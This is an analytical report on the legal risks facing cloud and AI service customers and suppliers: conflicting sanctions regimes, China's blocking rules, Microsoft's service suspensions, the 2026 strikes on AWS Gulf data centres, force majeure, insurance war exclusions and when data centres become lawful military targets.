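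In the leading case, Telekom Deutschland ended its phone and internet contracts in 2018 with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under renewed US sanctions. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that a company may end such a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests that the company was complying with US sanctions listed in the EU's blocking statute, it must prove that it had another reason. Judges must also weigh the loss the company would suffer by continuing the contract, which mattered because Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States.

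China has two main instruments, both from 2021. The Blocking Rules let the Commerce Ministry forbid anyone in China to apply a particular foreign measure. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law lets Chinese companies sue anyone who carries out discriminatory foreign restrictions against them, even without a ministry order. In March 2025 the government added regulations that allow it to freeze "various types of property", according to the law firm Jones Day (2025). A regulation issued on 13 April 2026 created a list of "malicious entities" that promote improper foreign measures.

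The ministry issued its first blocking order on 2 May 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026). The order prohibits parties in China from applying US sanctions to five Chinese refineries accused of buying Iranian oil. An American bank with a branch in Shanghai now faces a true conflict, because it can break American law by paying one of these refineries or Chinese law by refusing to.

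Checking a customer can also create a conflict, even before a developer refuses anyone service. American rules push suppliers to investigate who owns a Chinese customer, but another Chinese regulation of 2026 lets officials punish supply-chain investigations in China that break Chinese law. A developer could therefore get into trouble for sending a questionnaire. In May, Beijing also forbade anyone in China to help the European Commission investigate subsidies to Nuctech, a maker of security scanners.

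### A US prohibition and a Chinese claim

The best test so far comes from banking. In July 2023, Haiyue Energy, a Chinese state-controlled company, tried to send about $40 million through two American banks to a Hong Kong oil trader, but the banks never completed the transfers. The US Treasury sanctioned the trader in February 2024, and the banks later told Haiyue that they had frozen the money or released it to the Treasury's sanctions office. In early 2026, Haiyue sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries in Beijing and Shanghai for the $40 million plus interest. Both cases were pending when Morrison Foerster wrote about them.

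A company in this position should first check whether both laws bind the same legal entity. Haiyue's payments went through banks in the United States, so the Chinese subsidiaries can argue that they did not carry out any sanctions. That defence may fail if the court treats the group as one business.

A company can then ask either government for permission. The US Treasury can license a forbidden transaction, and China's Blocking Rules let a company apply for an exemption from a blocking order. Permission from either government is enough to end the conflict. The Chinese exemption procedure does not cover a claim brought only under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, so Haiyue's opponents would have to seek a US license.

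A company can settle with a claimant that, like Haiyue, is not itself under sanctions. Paying a sanctioned claimant would need a Treasury licence. A company may also have an independent reason for ending the service. For example, a developer that cut off a customer for using fake accounts to copy its model could defend that decision under its own terms if it recorded the reason at the time.

If none of this works, the company has to choose which law to break. Most American companies will obey Washington because wilful sanctions violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, and American courts rarely accept foreign law as an excuse. In 2001 a federal judge in Pennsylvania let a prosecution over sales to Cuba proceed despite foreign blocking laws, which did not require anyone to sell to Cuba.

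Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models in China, so they have few assets there for a court to seize. The cloud providers and chip makers they depend on have much more to lose.

### Nayara Energy, July 2025

The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 per cent of Nayara, which runs a refinery with about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity. The EU imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025. According to Rediff (2025), Microsoft suspended Nayara's email, Teams and other services on 28 July, and the Delhi High Court took up Nayara's petition the same day.

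Nayara complained that Microsoft had cut it off from its own data despite "fully paid-up licences", according to PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). In a statement quoted by S&P Global, it blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions. It also argued that EU sanctions bound neither the United States nor India (Dhanam's *Delhi HC notice to Microsoft over suspension of services*). WorldECR (2025) reported that Microsoft did not answer requests for comment, so its side of the dispute is mostly missing.

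Microsoft restored the services on the morning of 30 July, before the hearing. Nayara announced that the court had disposed of the case in its favour, but Informist's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea in HC after Microsoft restores critical svcs* (2025) reported that Nayara had withdrawn its petition and that the court had left it free to return. The court recorded that the immediate grievance was resolved, which fits Informist's version better. It did not decide whether an Indian contract overrides European sanctions.

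Nayara's legal argument was incomplete because EU sanctions also bind companies incorporated in the EU and apply to business done even partly there. If an Irish subsidiary or engineers in Europe provided part of the service, Microsoft had reason to worry. It may have found a way to serve Nayara without that subsidiary or those engineers, or concluded that the sanctions did not apply. Nayara, an Indian customer of an American supplier, was therefore exposed to European law, and would not have seen this risk by watching only the United States.

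### The prosecutor's email

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for war crimes and other grave offences. It claims jurisdiction over crimes committed in its member states, even by citizens of countries that never joined, such as the United States and Israel. The US government rejects that claim. In February 2025 President Trump sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, barring Americans from providing services to him.

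In May, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) cited court staff who said that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Microsoft (2025) replied on 28 May that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that "resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never suspended its services to the court.

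On 10 February 2026, Microsoft's British head of corporate affairs, Hugh Milward, told a parliamentary committee that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to disconnect Khan (Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026)). When a member objected that Microsoft had to follow the sanctions and so Khan was cut off, Milward answered "We did", then added that the court could switch its own users on and off. Microsoft later apologised to the committee and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

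Accounts differ on who disconnected Khan, but somebody had to for the court to keep using Microsoft's services, because American law barred Microsoft from serving him but not from serving the court. No Dutch or European law required the disconnection. A foreign customer that has broken no law can therefore lose part of a service because the supplier's home state has sanctioned one of the customer's employees.

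The exposure grew on 9 October 2026, when the United States sanctioned the court itself. The measures have a six-month wind-down period and exempt some services, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026). The Asser Institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026) cites a court official's estimate that over 90 per cent of the court's work depended directly or indirectly on American companies at the start of 2025. The court reportedly began replacing Microsoft's software with openDesk, an open-source alternative, a year before it was sanctioned.

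The EU could add the American order to the annex of its blocking statute. In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) urges the Commission to do so before the temporary licence expires. EconoTimes (2026) reported in *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* that the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called this step a last resort. The Turkish news agency Anadolu (2026) reported that the justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, still gave no clear answer on 4 December.

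Adding the order to the statute would help most with European banks and software firms that might drop the court out of caution, since they would need a reason other than the sanctions. It would do little about Microsoft's American parent, which would still be bound by US law. Microsoft's Irish subsidiary would be under pressure from both sides but would not face a true conflict, because the American order directly binds only US persons. The statute would forbid the subsidiary to drop the court to comply with the sanctions, but the order exposes foreign companies that serve the court to secondary sanctions, as the Coalition for the ICC notes. The subsidiary might also struggle to keep the service running without its parent's help.

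### Data that may not leave a war zone

Data localisation laws require companies to keep certain data inside a country. In peacetime this protects the data from foreign governments, but in a war it can keep the data in a place under attack. The United Arab Emirates requires banks to keep their main customer records in the country and restricts sending health data abroad. Abuwasel (2026) explains in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* that Gulf governments also require local hosting for much of their own data, and that contractors must often host locally to bid for government work.

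When Iranian strikes damaged Amazon's data centres in March 2026, a bank that left its records there risked losing them, especially if its backups were in the same region, but copying them to Frankfurt might have broken the data localisation law. Abuwasel warns that emergency transfers may violate the laws that required the data to be stored locally. The conflicting duties can come from the same state, because regulators usually expect a bank to keep operating as well as to keep its records in the country.

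The remedy is to change the law before the attack. Ukraine's parliament did this about a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, allowing the government to move its data to foreign clouds. Estonia keeps copies of important state records in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, a data centre under Estonian control with protections like those of a diplomatic mission. A private company can't create such an embassy, but it can ask its regulator for advance permission to move encrypted copies in an emergency.

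### Buying sovereign services

Governments have responded by buying cloud and AI services that they hope foreign states cannot switch off. In October 2025 the European Commission opened a €180 million cloud tender that scored bidders partly on their exposure to foreign law. France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement with Mistral in January 2026. The word "sovereign" covers arrangements with very different protection:

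| Arrangement | What Washington could still stop |
|---|---|
| An American provider's data centre in Europe | The service itself, and all support |
| American software run by a European company | Updates and new licences |
| A European provider running an open-weight model | Supplies of new American chips |

The first arrangement solves the problem of where data is located but not who controls it. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French data without France's consent.

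The Gulf states have concentrated on building computing capacity at home. Stargate UAE, a campus planned for 5 gigawatts in Abu Dhabi, is part of a partnership with the United States. In November 2025 the United States authorised state-backed companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each. The buyers gain local control over data, but they still need American licences to expand, and a bigger campus may increase that dependence.

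### China's limits on chips and on selling AI companies

China restricts purchases as well as supplies. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30 per cent complete. An American export licence does not help Nvidia if its customers are forbidden to buy. Nvidia loses a market but does not face conflicting duties, because it can obey both governments by selling nothing.

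China also ordered the reversal of Meta's purchase of an AI company that had moved abroad. Manus makes an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until it moved to Singapore in mid-2025 and laid off staff in China. Meta completed its purchase of Manus in late December for about $2 billion. China's Commerce Ministry announced a review on 8 January 2026, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). On 27 April the state planning agency prohibited the investment in a one-line statement and ordered the parties to withdraw from the deal (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*).

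Undoing Meta's completed acquisition of Manus was difficult. The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China's block* reported that Beijing wanted Manus's Chinese assets restored to their original state within several weeks. In June, early investors including Tencent planned to buy the company back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In August, Manus told some users that it would delete data they had created since the day of Meta's purchase and gave them until 23 August to save copies (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026)). TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that the founders were running Manus independently again by September.

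Meta faced no conflicting legal commands, because no American or Singaporean law required it to keep Manus. Manus had moved its head office to Singapore, but Beijing still had power over it. A customer that checked only where Manus was registered would have missed the risk to its own data.

### Can a contract promise uninterrupted service?

A supplier cannot promise that its service will continue despite a government order, because the people who would have to keep it running may face prison for doing so. It can, however, promise to pay if such an order interrupts the service.

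A court in one country can enforce a debt even when another country has forbidden the debtor to pay. In 1986 the United States froze Libyan assets, and Bankers Trust, an American bank, refused to pay out a Libyan bank's deposits. In 1987 the High Court in London ordered it to pay about $292 million, because English law governed the relevant account and the bank could pay in London without doing anything illegal in New York. The US Treasury then licensed the payment. A cloud customer would have a harder case if keeping the service running required engineers or servers in the United States. The customer would also need a contract that, unlike AWS's standard terms, did not excuse the supplier for obeying government orders.

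Microsoft has offered something more limited. Milward told the committee that the company would defend government customers in American courts "all the way to the extreme end" and had contractually committed to supporting them. In 2025 Microsoft also promised European governments that it would store backup copies of its code in Switzerland. Microsoft can keep a promise to litigate, but litigation alone is too slow. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two models within hours of an American order, and Commerce withdrew the order before any judge ruled on it.

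As a customer, the US government has been less willing to accept this risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 required suppliers to get government approval before disabling or degrading a model that American forces depend on. A foreign customer cannot impose such a rule on an American supplier that Washington has ordered to stop serving it.

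A customer is best protected by what it already holds when the order arrives. Current copies of its data let it move to another supplier, and an open-weight model on its own machines keeps running without a supplier. The model will gradually fall behind newer ones, but a hospital or a ministry can plan for that more easily than for a sudden loss of service.

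## War damage, service contracts and insurance

After Iran attacked Amazon's Gulf data centres in March 2026, customers that had copies of their data in another country could restart elsewhere, while some that had none lost their data permanently. Amazon probably owes those that lost data very little, because its standard terms leave most of the risk of war with customers. A supplier with a less carefully written contract might owe far more, depending partly on which country's law applies.

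### How the Gulf regions failed

AWS divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres that run separately from the other zones so that one failure does not stop them all. The UAE region had three zones. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on 1 March, objects struck a data centre in zone mec1-az2 and started a fire, according to AWS's incident log (AWS, 2026). The fire department cut the power, including the generators. AWS called this a "localized power issue" and advised customers to use the other two zones. Shortly before 10 a.m. the next day, a second zone, mec1-az3, began to fail, so a customer that had just moved there had to move again. AWS first mentioned drones about 36 hours after the first strike.

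The log records the two zones failing about 17 hours apart, although Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, and Abuwasel both attributed the failure of normal recovery plans to simultaneous strikes. AWS's main storage service, S3, can survive the complete loss of one zone, and it worked normally until the second zone failed. It then returned errors on a large scale, disrupting other services that depended on it. Machines already running in the third zone kept running, but customers could not start new ones anywhere in the region. The disruption also affected Bedrock, through which AWS sells access to AI models. Christian listed three large UAE banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing app Careem among the businesses with outages.

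In March, a drone strike close to a data centre in Bahrain damaged one AWS zone. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the disruption of a second zone in April took the whole region offline. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the March strikes and cited Amazon's support for the US military. That claim does not establish whether the buildings were lawful targets.

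On 2 March, AWS estimated that recovery would take "at least a day". On 30 April, it changed the estimate to "several months" and announced that it had suspended the relevant billing in both regions. On 15 September, it said it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in mec1-az2. It was still trying to recover data from the other two UAE zones. AWS said most customers had re-established their operations in other regions, but did not say how many had lost data.

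A company whose only copy of its data was in mec1-az2 had no warning, because the zone lost power almost at once. Customers in Bahrain had weeks of warning, because AWS began urging them on 2 March to copy their data to another region and the second zone did not fail until April. A court would probably have less sympathy for one that ignored this advice, unless a data localisation law prevented it from moving its data.

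### Four reasons for not performing

Force majeure, impossibility, frustration and illegality overlap, and people often use the words interchangeably.

Under English and New York law, force majeure excuses a party only if a contract clause provides for it, and only on the terms of that clause. The UAE's civil code excuses a party that force majeure prevents from performing, even if the contract doesn't mention it.

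Impossibility means that nobody could perform, for example because a fire destroyed the only servers holding a customer's data. English law treats this as one form of frustration, which ends a contract when an event makes performance radically different from what the parties agreed. The doctrine goes back to *Taylor v. Caldwell* (1863), in which a music hall burned down before the concerts it had been hired for. New York lawyers use "frustration" more narrowly, for cases where a party can still perform but the deal has lost its purpose. A company that rented a stand at a trade fair might claim frustration if a war cancelled the fair.

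Illegality applies when the law forbids performance. AWS was briefly in this position on the afternoon of 1 March, when it had to wait for permission to turn the power back on after the fire. Until then, it could not lawfully have run even undamaged servers.

| | English law | New York law | UAE law (1985 code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force majeure | Excuses only what the clause covers | Excuses only what the clause covers, and courts read the clause narrowly | Applies even without a clause |
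| Impossibility | Ends the contract as a form of frustration | Excuses a party if the event destroyed the means of performance and was not foreseeable | Ends the contract automatically, along with the customer's duty to pay |
| Frustration | Ends the contract if performance becomes radically different | Excuses a party if the purpose of the contract has gone | Has no exact equivalent, but a court may rebalance a contract that has become oppressive |
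| Illegality | Ends the contract as a form of frustration | Excuses a party that government action prevents from performing | Generally counts as a kind of impossibility |

Article 249 of the UAE's 1985 code lets a court rebalance a contract. The court can reduce the price or extend a deadline without ending the contract, according to K&L Gates' *Conflict in the Middle East* (2026). A supplier might use this article if it could still host a customer in a surviving zone, but only at several times the expected cost.

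The UAE's 1985 civil code was still in force in March 2026. A new code replaced it on 1 June, though many of the changes clarify existing law, as Mayer Brown's *Examining the New UAE Civil Code* (2026) explained. Article 4 of the UAE's *Federal Decree by Law of 2025 Promulgating the Civil Transactions Law* (2025) rules out applying the new code to earlier facts and acts. According to Revera's *UAE New Civil Code*, the new code applies to contracts concluded on or after 1 June. The old code should still apply to the permanent losses AWS announced in September, because the attacks that caused them came before June. The UAE also has two financial free zones with their own courts and commercial law, and one of them, Abu Dhabi Global Market, applies English common law.

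### Does signing during a regional war defeat the excuse?

An airline or cloud provider that signs contracts in a region at war should expect the war to disrupt its business. Three Dubai courts, ending with the Court of Cassation, applied this reasoning in 2017 to a charter operator that had cancelled a flight after Saudi Arabia suddenly closed its airspace during the 2015 war in Yemen. As Abuwasel describes the judgments, the courts held that the operator had promised a result, the flight itself, and not merely reasonable care. They rejected force majeure because military disruption is foreseeable when a contract is signed during an active regional war. The Court of Cassation also held that the closure had made the flight impossible and dissolved the contract, and that the operator had to bear the loss.

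Abuwasel, a lawyer who practises in the UAE courts, argues that cloud providers in the Gulf will have to refund their customers in full and absorb their own costs unless their contracts clearly shift the risk of military disruption. He doesn't cite a court that has applied the judgments to a cloud service.

Abuwasel's account of the judgments also leaves unclear whether the operator broke the contract or impossibility ended it. The passenger could claim damages as well as a refund for a breach, but would normally get only the money back if impossibility ended the contract. Either ground could support his conclusion about refunds, but a customer that has lost irreplaceable data needs damages, which require a breach.

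A later Dubai case is more favourable to suppliers. In Commercial Case No. 1 of 2024, the Court of Cassation held that the outbreak of war between Russia and Ukraine was force majeure, according to K&L Gates. Pinsent Masons described what appears to be the same case, in which a customer sued over a shipment that the war had disrupted. The courts found that the war was unforeseeable when the parties signed, was beyond their control, and made performance impossible rather than just more expensive. They dismissed the claims for both damages and freight charges, which makes a full refund less certain than Abuwasel suggests.

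The two rulings are consistent if the signing date is decisive, because the charter operator signed during a war and the shipper signed before one. A customer that joined AWS's UAE region in 2022, the year it opened, has a weak argument that AWS should have expected Iranian drones. The argument is stronger for a contract from late 2025, after Iran had fought Israel and the United States that June, and strongest for a customer that signed up in Bahrain in mid-March 2026, when AWS itself was warning about the conflict.

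A contract that keeps changing is harder to date. Customers accept each new version of the AWS agreement by continuing to use the service, and AWS's *Recent Changes* shows that it revised the liability terms on 9 September 2025. A customer could argue that the parties renewed the contract on that date, three months after the June war. But a court might well decide that a routine update does not restart a contract made in 2022.

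A court also has to decide exactly what the supplier should have foreseen. States at war often close their airspace, but Abuwasel himself calls the March strikes the first publicly confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider. A supplier could have expected a war without expecting it to reach commercial servers. That argument is good for damage from the first strike but poor for later damage.

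English law would treat foreseeability as one factor among several. The more clearly the parties could have predicted an event, the harder it is to say that it frustrated their contract, but foresight alone does not rule out frustration. New York is stricter about impossibility. In *Kel Kim v. Central Markets* (1987), its highest court required an event that the parties could not have "foreseen or guarded against in the contract". If a force majeure clause names war, as the AWS clause does, both systems usually give more weight to the contract's wording, because the parties have foreseen war and agreed who bears the risk. Signing in a dangerous region therefore matters most to suppliers that left war out of their contracts.

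War also does not excuse an earlier breach. MEED's *Force majeure will not cure pre-existing construction industry breaches* drew that rule from a Dubai judgment about the 2023 war in Sudan. If a supplier had promised nightly copies to a second site and never made them, the strike would not excuse that failure. Suppliers also need good records, because Chambers' *A Hard Lesson from Dubai's Court of Cassation* says Dubai courts expect official, authenticated evidence of what caused a delay.

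### What Amazon had promised

AWS's standard customers in the UAE and Bahrain contract with a Luxembourg company. Luxembourg law governs their agreement, and disputes go to Luxembourg's courts. Luxembourg's civil code excuses a party that force majeure prevents from performing, and its courts generally require the event to be external, unforeseeable and unavoidable. English, New York and UAE law matter mainly for large customers that negotiated their own terms, and for customers of other suppliers. UAE law could also apply if a UAE court agreed to hear a claim despite the Luxembourg clause.

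AWS hardly needs the force majeure clause to defend against a claim for lost data, because it had promised customers very little. It agreed to take reasonable measures to help them secure their content, but did not guarantee that the content would not be lost, and customers had to make their own backups. AWS also promised not to move their data out of the region they had chosen unless a law or government order required it. That promise protects privacy, but it also prevented AWS from copying all the data to Frankfurt on its own initiative when the drones attacked.

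Other clauses limit what a customer can recover if AWS does break the contract. Neither side is liable to the other for lost profits, the value of the customer's content or, apart from service credits, unavailable services. Any remaining liability is capped at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. The current agreement dates from 1 June 2026, after the strikes. These limits were probably much the same in March, since the last recorded revision of the liability terms was in September 2025.

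Service credits wouldn't have helped either. AWS's *Amazon Compute Service Level Agreement* (2022) sets a target of 99.5 per cent monthly uptime for a single rented machine. If uptime falls below 95 per cent, which takes about 37 hours of failure in a 31-day month, the customer gets a credit for the whole month's charge. But the agreement excludes failures caused by force majeure. The customer can use a credit only against future bills, and must claim it by the end of the second billing cycle after the incident. For the March failure, that deadline passed months before AWS announced the permanent losses. AWS does, however, automatically waive the charge for any hour in which a rented machine is down for more than six minutes.

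The backup rule is reasonable for most businesses, because only the customer knows which files are worth paying to back up, and AWS sells the tools to do it. The rule is harsher for a customer whose government forbids it to store data abroad, because two copies in Bahrain would not have survived. AWS acknowledged that the damage there exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand.

### What one customer could recover

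Suppose a logistics company in Dubai pays a hosting supplier a fixed $10,000 on the first of each month. The one-year contract specifies machines in mec1-az2, has no war clause and does not limit liability. The company has paid for March. Its only copy of its shipping records was in that zone, and rebuilding them will cost $600,000.

The service worked for 16.5 of the 744 hours in March, so the company received about $222 worth of hosting and paid about $9,778 for hosting it did not get. Whether it can also recover the $600,000 depends on whether the attack excuses the supplier.

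| Governing law | What the supplier has to show | What the customer gets back if the supplier succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| English | The attack made hosting impossible or radically different from what the parties agreed | Up to $10,000, less any allowance for the supplier's expenses and the hosting already provided |
| New York | The attack destroyed the means of performance, and the supplier could not have foreseen it or guarded against it | About $9,778 |
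| UAE (1985 code) | The attack was unforeseeable at signing and made hosting impossible | Probably about $9,778, though the claimant in the Ukraine shipping case failed to recover its freight charges |

The English figure comes from the Law Reform (Frustrated Contracts) Act 1943, which lets a customer recover money it paid before the contract ended. Parliament passed it a year after a Polish company asked the House of Lords for the return of a £1,000 deposit on machines that an English manufacturer could not deliver to occupied Poland. The company won, but the judges had no power to let the manufacturer keep anything for the work it had already done, and the Act gave courts that power.

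If the supplier fails to prove its excuse, the claim under any of these laws starts at about $610,000, which is the unused fee plus the cost of the records. The supplier would then argue that it had no reason to expect a business to keep only one copy of its records, or that the customer contributed to its own loss. New York law is probably the worst for this supplier. War clauses are common in hosting contracts, so a judge could easily find that the supplier could have guarded against the attack by including one. An English court would probably excuse the supplier, because the contract specified machines that no longer work. The result in Dubai would depend heavily on when the parties signed.

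Adding AWS's terms to the same contract affects the result much more than changing the governing law does. With those terms, the customer would get nothing for its lost records under any of the three laws, unless the supplier committed serious misconduct. If the contract had AWS's 12-month cap but not its exclusion for lost content, the customer could recover at most $120,000, even after proving a breach.

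The customer may still owe the monthly fee, because a war clause can excuse the supplier without releasing the customer. If the customer kept paying from 1 April until AWS's announcement on 15 September, it would have spent another $60,000 on a service it did not receive. The UAE code gives the clearest protection, since the duty to pay lapses along with the service. In New York, a customer can usually stop paying when the supplier fails to perform, even if the failure is excusable. An English court would look at the clause first. In *Metropolitan Water Board v. Dick, Kerr* (1918), the House of Lords held that a clause about delays did not keep a reservoir contract in force when a wartime order stopped the work indefinitely. The date the contract ended may also be uncertain, since nobody knew on 2 March that the zone would never return.

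### War exclusions in insurance

A customer that cannot recover its losses from its supplier will turn to its insurer. Abuwasel notes that standard policies for property damage and business interruption often exclude acts of war. Interruption cover usually pays only when insured damage causes the interruption, so excluding war damage also excludes the income lost because of it. Describing the loss as fire or water damage would probably not help, because many war exclusions extend to losses that war causes indirectly.

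In one well-known case, the drug maker Merck defeated a war exclusion in its property insurance. In June 2017 NotPetya, malicious software that the US government attributed to Russia's military, spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, and its insurers cited an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action". In May 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck because the exclusion required some involvement of military action and did not cover a cyberattack on a civilian company. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's highest court could decide the case.

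The Merck ruling offers little help after the Gulf strikes, because a drone attack in an armed conflict is a military action in the ordinary sense, and Iran's claim of responsibility makes it easier for an insurer to prove who was behind the strikes. The ruling would be more useful to a customer that lost data in an Iranian hacking campaign, if its policy still had the old wording. Since March 2023, the Lloyd's insurance market has required its stand-alone cyber policies to exclude losses from war and from state-backed cyberattacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

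Many cyber insurance policies pay for restoring data only after a hack or a computer malfunction. If a drone destroyed the servers, an insurer could therefore refuse the claim without relying on the war exclusion.

Companies can buy separate cover for war and political violence, though Abuwasel describes these policies as complex and heavily contested. Whether a policy pays can also depend on when the damage occurs. If a data-centre policy had allowed the insurer to cancel at a few days' notice, as shipping policies did, it might have covered the damage in Bahrain in March but not the damage in April.

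### Claims against the attacking state

A company is unlikely to get compensation from Iran, which caused the damage. During the Spanish-American War of 1898, the US Navy cut a British company's undersea telegraph cables to disrupt Spanish military communications. Britain brought the company's claim against the United States, and an arbitral tribunal rejected it in 1923 in *Cuba Submarine Telegraph Company*. The tribunal held that a state need not pay for private property that it destroys in a legitimate act of war. The company's licences had required it to carry the Spanish government's messages, which connected its cables to the enemy's war effort.

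Abuwasel considers the award a direct warning to cloud companies, because their data centres also serve both civilian and military customers. The comparison is good, but the award helps Iran only if the strikes were legitimate acts of war. If they were unlawful, Iran would owe reparation under international law.

Any compensation would be hard to collect. Courts in most countries give foreign states immunity from claims over military operations, and the American exception for state sponsors of terrorism mainly covers death and injury. Amazon or its customers would usually need a government to take up their claim. Companies have recovered money this way before. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, a United Nations commission paid about $52 billion to individuals, companies and governments, mostly out of Iraqi oil revenue. But Iraq had lost the war, and the Security Council had imposed the scheme.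 Iran has not been defeated in that way, and Russia or China could veto a similar resolution.

### A developer that serves its model from a lost data centre

Suppose a developer runs its model in mec1-az2 and sells access to a hospital in Abu Dhabi. AWS's force majeure clause covers only AWS's obligations to the developer, so the developer needs a clause in its own contract with the hospital to be excused as well.

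MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) shows the same position in practice. MongoDB, whose database service runs on AWS and other clouds, told customers on 3 September that there were no recovery options for data held only in AWS's Bahrain region. It could only pass on AWS's estimate that recovery would take several months.

A general war clause may not protect the developer. The hospital can argue that the developer's own decision to use a single zone caused the failure, and that a second site would have prevented it. A clause that specifically covers the failure of a cloud provider would protect the developer better, especially if the contract also stated where the model ran.

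The developer also has a weaker impossibility defense than an ordinary hosting company. A drone can destroy the machines that run a model, but the developer almost certainly has copies of the weights elsewhere. It could serve the hospital from Frankfurt within days or hours if it could find enough chips. But it may be unable to replace material it stored for the hospital, such as uploaded documents, past conversations, or a version of the model adapted to the hospital's records. A court could therefore excuse that loss and still hold the developer liable for failing to restore ordinary access.

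The developer has a much better argument that it could not perform if it promised to process everything inside the UAE, because moving the service to Frankfurt would break that promise and perhaps the law. A hospital that asked for local processing therefore has a weaker claim when that processing fails.

The AWS agreement also requires the developer to defend AWS and cover its losses if the hospital sues AWS directly, because the agreement makes customers responsible for disputes with their own users. The 12-month cap does not apply to that duty. A developer that paid AWS $120,000 in the year before the strike could recover no more than that from AWS, even for a proven breach, but might have to pay several times as much to cover the hospital's claim against AWS.

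## When data centres and staff become lawful targets

Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres could be lawful only if the buildings were military objectives. International humanitarian law applies different tests to buildings and to the people who work in them, so an attacker may be allowed to destroy a data centre but not to target its engineers.

### The test for a military objective

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets a two-part test for when an object is a lawful target. The object must "make an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either part is civilian, and a deliberate attack on it is unlawful. For data centres, the most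 important criteria are "use" (what armed forces do with the building now) and "purpose" (what they intend to do with it later).

Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a data centre is a lawful target only if that particular building serves the military, so Amazon's cloud contract with the Pentagon does not make every Amazon site a target. Attacking the building must also offer a real military advantage, not a speculative one. On the prevailing view, an attacker who is unsure whether a building qualifies must treat it as civilian.

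Three more rules apply even when a building qualifies as a military objective. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The attacker must take precautions, such as verifying the target and choosing weapons that reduce civilian harm. The defender must do what is feasible to protect civilians under its control, which under the Protocol includes not placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. If the defender neglects this duty, the attacker's obligations still apply. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) point out in *Data Centers at War* that where data centres are built in peacetime may determine how much danger civilians face later.

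### Who is bound by what

Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to the Protocol. The UAE and Bahrain are, but the Protocol applies only between parties, so customary law governs their conflict with Iran. Customary law contains the same two-part test and the same rules on proportionality and precautions. Russia and Ukraine are both parties, so the Protocol applies to their attacks on each other's data centres.

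Customary law leaves more room for disagreement about what the words mean. The Pentagon's law of war manual, for example, treats an object as contributing to military action if it helps to sustain a war effort, as oil exports might. Most other states and the ICRC reject that reading. Iran could cite the Pentagon's reading to justify attacking a profitable American technology company, although it would still have to show a definite military advantage.

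### A data centre that hosts banks and a targeting unit

Some military uses of a data centre do not make it a target. Just Security gives the example of storing personnel records for civilian park rangers who work for the US Army. Timing matters too. The Intercept (2026) reported that Anthropic built Claude partly on 500,000 chips in an Amazon data centre in Indiana, and asked Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard, whether that made the site a target. He replied that it depends on what the site is doing when the bomb hits.

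| What the data centre does for the armed forces | Does it contribute effectively to military action? |
|---|---|
| Runs a model that helps to plan operations or choose targets | Yes |
| Adapts a model that forces are using in current operations | Probably |
| Trained a model before the war, and has no military role now | No |
| Stores records unconnected with military capability | No |

Suppose a data centre in the Gulf runs payment systems for several banks, and one of its halls runs a model that an air force uses to rank targets. The building clearly meets the first part of the test. The second part is harder, because the air force may be able to switch to another data centre within seconds.

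Experts disagree about whether such backups matter. Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues (2025), in *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations*, a report by the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, argue that an attacker may struggle to show a definite advantage if the traffic can move elsewhere. Without one, the building remains civilian. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), holds that the assessment must ignore backups. Under Just Security's middle position, destroying one of several copies gives a definite but small advantage, and the attacker must count it as small when judging proportionality.

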